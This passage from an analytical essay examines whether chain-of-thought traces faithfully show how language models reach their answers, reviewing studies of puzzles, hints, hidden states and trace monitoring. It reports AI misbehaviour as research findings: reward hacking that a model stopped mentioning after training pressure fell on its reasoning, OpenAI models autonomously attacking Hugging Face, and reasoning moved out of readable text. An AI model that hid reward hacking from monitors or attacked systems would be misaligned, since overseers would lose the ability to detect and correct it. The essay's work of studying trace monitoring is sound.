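Two of their supporting arguments are weaker. They cite Dualformer, a successor to Searchformer, as a case of better performance with wrong traces. Its developers randomly removed steps from A*'s logs before training, but removing steps doesn't make the remaining ones false. They also argue that a written "aha" can't mark a realization, because the model has no internal state that could suddenly change and its next pass differs only by one extra token. But a model's activations do change as it writes, even though its weights stay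 fixed. On the Python question in *Reasoning Theater*, R1's text changed together with the answer that a probe read from its activations.

Their practical warning doesn't depend on these arguments. In an experiment they cite, people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend verifying the solution rather than relying on the trace. This is good advice for Sudoku, where a program can check the solution instantly, but people often read a trace because they have no way to verify the answer.

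Kambhampati and colleagues also hold a narrower position than their slogan suggests. They accept that a trace may sometimes be meaningful, but think this may be a coincidence that users can't rely on. They exempt an agent's calls to outside tools, because these commit the model to something in its environment. Their doubts therefore apply to the text a planning agent writes before moving a block, but not to the move itself.

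### Whether hidden states do the main work

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, separates three possible reasons why a model does better when it writes a trace. The improvement might come from the content of the words, from the extra computation that any added tokens allow, or from the model's hidden states, the activations that carry its intermediate results. Wang recommends studying hidden states by default, but leaves open that some tasks may differ.

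The evidence Wang reviews includes probes that predict whether an answer will be right before the text makes this clear. In other studies, researchers improved reasoning by steering a few internal features, without asking for a written trace. Some systems reason entirely in activations and outperform models that write out their reasoning on tasks that require backtracking. Wang acknowledges that many of these comparisons don't control for the amount of computation.

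Wang asks for three findings to support the rival view that the words matter most. Changing a relevant step should change the answer accordingly when the amount of computation is held fixed. The same amount of computation without the relevant content should not produce the same effect. And the answer should not be determined before the model writes the steps.

Studies of arithmetic have come close to running each of these tests separately. Zhu and colleagues made edits, Puduppully and colleagues swapped traces, and Kudo and colleagues read activations. No study has combined all three tests on one model, but the written content seems to matter more in multi-step arithmetic than Wang's default would suggest.

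It is also hard to test whether words or hidden states are "primary", because a written step can affect the answer only by changing later hidden states. If editing a step changes the answer as expected, the result fits both views. For an audit, the more important questions are whether the answer depends on the step and whether the step's plain meaning predicts how.

Wang makes an exception for tasks in which the visible steps are built into the procedure, for example because a solver or tool executes them. This exception covers puzzle tests such as *SymStep* and the tool version of *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, where the model can make progress only by submitting steps to a program. Success on these tests guarantees that the submitted steps mattered, but a model's freely written reasoning about a contract may not have affected its conclusion.

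### Whether incomplete means unfaithful

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (July 2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues accept traces as a form of communication that can help experts check solutions and developers find bugs, but they deny that traces are enough to explain how a model reached its answer. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

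They call a trace faithful only if its steps are correct, its conclusion depends on those steps, and the steps disclose all the relevant causes of the conclusion. Requiring correct steps makes this definition stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's, since a trace that accurately records a mistake would fail. Puzzle checkers test whether the steps are correct, and edits test whether the conclusion depends on them, but neither tests whether the steps disclose all the relevant causes.

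Barez and colleagues propose a simple test of the second condition. A statement was irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The test can mislead when a model silently corrects the false statement, as in the planted-error experiments.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) address the third condition in a December 2025 reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. A Transformer does much of its computation in parallel, so any account of it in sentences must omit some of it. They gave three small models questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed answer, and examined the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. For every model, dataset and type of hint, at least 80% of these traces did not mention the hint.

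They then applied other tests to the traces that had failed. When they replaced the whole trace with dots, the smallest Llama model changed its answer in about 20–40% of cases with the professor hint, and the other two models mostly did so in under 20%. In another test, they altered a model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For the same Llama model, at least half of the traces they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This standard was low, because a trace needed only one such step to pass.

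Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one in 16 would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this was close to 90% for a Gemma model and below 50% for the two Llama models. They interpret the rise with more attempts as a sign of incompleteness. But the chance rises whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally. If each trace mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k traces does so is

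1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 13% and k = 16, the result is 89%. Someone reading a single trace would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For two other types of hint, one in the question's metadata and one made of black squares next to the answers, extra attempts barely helped.

Their better argument is that a hint can influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it. A professor's supposed opinion might lead a model to recall different facts, write them down and base its answer on them. Editing those facts would then change the answer, so the model relied on the trace, even though a reader wouldn't learn why it chose those facts. A trace that omits the hint therefore doesn't show that the written steps played no part. But an incomplete trace is still a problem for anyone who needs to know what influenced the answer.

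### Traces that a model needs

If a model has to write out steps to reach an answer, those steps must contain something useful. Otherwise, the text doesn't have to match the computation. According to Wang, this distinction also matters in safety work, where traces are most useful for monitoring when the harmful behavior itself requires complex step-by-step computation.

A model usually needs its trace to solve long multiplications and large logic puzzles, but many everyday questions only require it to recall a fact. Results showing that models follow edited calculations are therefore too optimistic a guide to questions that only require recall. The swapped-trace maze results are too pessimistic a guide to work that requires many dependent steps, because small models could solve the mazes without a meaningful search.

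How much a model's accuracy falls when it has to answer without a trace is thus more informative than whether the task is a puzzle. Researchers can also measure this drop on open-ended tasks, as long as they can score the answers. However, a large drop doesn't guarantee that the trace is correct, or that the model benefited from the trace's content rather than just its length.

Some open-ended work probably resembles the hard puzzles in this respect. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' traces was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). This is some evidence against ignoring traces. But reconstructing a known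 attack is easier than detecting one in progress, because investigators already know what to look for.

### Influences that a trace leaves out

A checker tests the claims a model wrote. On open-ended tasks, people often worry about an influence the model didn't mention, such as a user's opinion that swayed a diagnosis.

Suppose the prompt for the 4×4 Sudoku includes a leaked solution whose first row is 1, 2, 3, 4. The model copies the 4 into the row's last cell and writes, "Row 1 lacks only a 4." The placement is legal and forced, and the stated reason is true. If the model did this for every cell, the whole trace would pass. Another model could deduce every digit from the clues and write the same text. The checker has to return the same verdict in both cases because it receives the same puzzle and trace, so a fully valid Sudoku trace can't show whether the model used the leak.

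Barez and colleagues describe a prompt containing the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model might copy the 32 into its calculation of a triangle's perimeter without mentioning where it came from. A checker would catch the error because the correct sum is 30, but it would have passed the copied step if the planted line had given 30.

In puzzles with one solution, a hidden influence leads to an error whenever it favors a different answer. Many open-ended tasks have several defensible answers, so a hidden influence can change the model's answer without causing an error. For example, a model might prefer one job applicant because of a remark in the prompt and then justify the choice with true statements about that applicant's experience. Puzzle validity therefore overstates how likely a trace on another task is to disclose what influenced the answer.

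Puzzles could still help to study omissions if researchers planted influences. For example, Sourav and Balwani's notice about an overseer made a model give more false verdicts on unsatisfiable formulas. An experimenter could add such a notice, identify the verdicts that changed, and count how many of the traces behind them mentioned the notice. The logic checker would identify the wrong verdicts, but someone would still have to read the traces to find mentions of the notice.

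### Pressure on the trace during training

Nobody trained the small maze models to write readable traces or penalized them for what they wrote, but developers of general-purpose models sometimes do shape the text of traces. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and DeepSeek retrained it on curated examples to make them more readable. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the retraining lowered accuracy and brought no measured gain in the traces' validity.

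Penalties can also change what a model discloses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

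If the 26% increase is a fair measure of how much the number of hacks grew, these figures imply the following changes for every 100 hacks at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop therefore seems to reflect a change in vocabulary more than a fall in the number of hacks the model discussed. A search of the traces for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the behavior got worse.

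In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The affected run wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the incident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

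Puzzle results from models trained without pressure on their reasoning traces overstate how accurately models trained with it report their reasoning. The gap is smaller when developers keep rewards and penalties away from the trace, but outsiders usually can't confirm that they have, and Google's penalty reached the trace by accident.

The same problem could arise in puzzles if developers rewarded every step that passes a checker. A model might learn to write acceptable steps that it doesn't use to reach its answer. More of its steps would pass, but this would be weaker evidence that the model relied on them than it would be for a model that had never received such a reward.

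### Traces that outsiders can't read

Most of the puzzle studies needed the full trace, either to replay or to edit it. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the actual traces of their leading models, although they charge for the hidden tokens. Users may see a summary instead.

A summary may leave out a mistake that the model later corrected, which makes the reasoning look cleaner than it was. It may also leave out a valid deduction, so that a sound conclusion looks unsupported. A checker can test the claims in a summary, but it can't locate the first error in the original trace. Outsiders also can't edit hidden steps, so they have to use weaker tests, such as Pan and Pan's edits to the task.

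Puzzle studies overstate how thoroughly an outsider could audit a leading commercial model, though developers and evaluators with special access can apply more of the methods. Most step-by-step evidence comes from open-weight models and small models trained for research, which differ from commercial models in size, training and sometimes design. The studies also don't show whether the hidden reasoning traces of commercial models are more or less faithful than open ones.

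Changes in model design could reduce how much of a model's reasoning even a full trace contains. In September 2026, Kahn reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of its Astra model. This design, also called a looped Transformer, lets the model do more computation before it has to write anything down. Kahn reports that part of Astra's reasoning is therefore not in natural language. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

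Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Suppose an older model can do five dependent calculations before it has to write a result, and a deeper one can do ten. On a 100-step problem, the deeper model still needs to write intermediate results, but only about half as many. On an eight-step problem, it might need none. A puzzle that forced the older model to write down steps may therefore not force the deeper one to. Results from older designs would then overstate how much a new model relies on its written steps, and researchers would have to measure again how long a problem must be before the model needs them.
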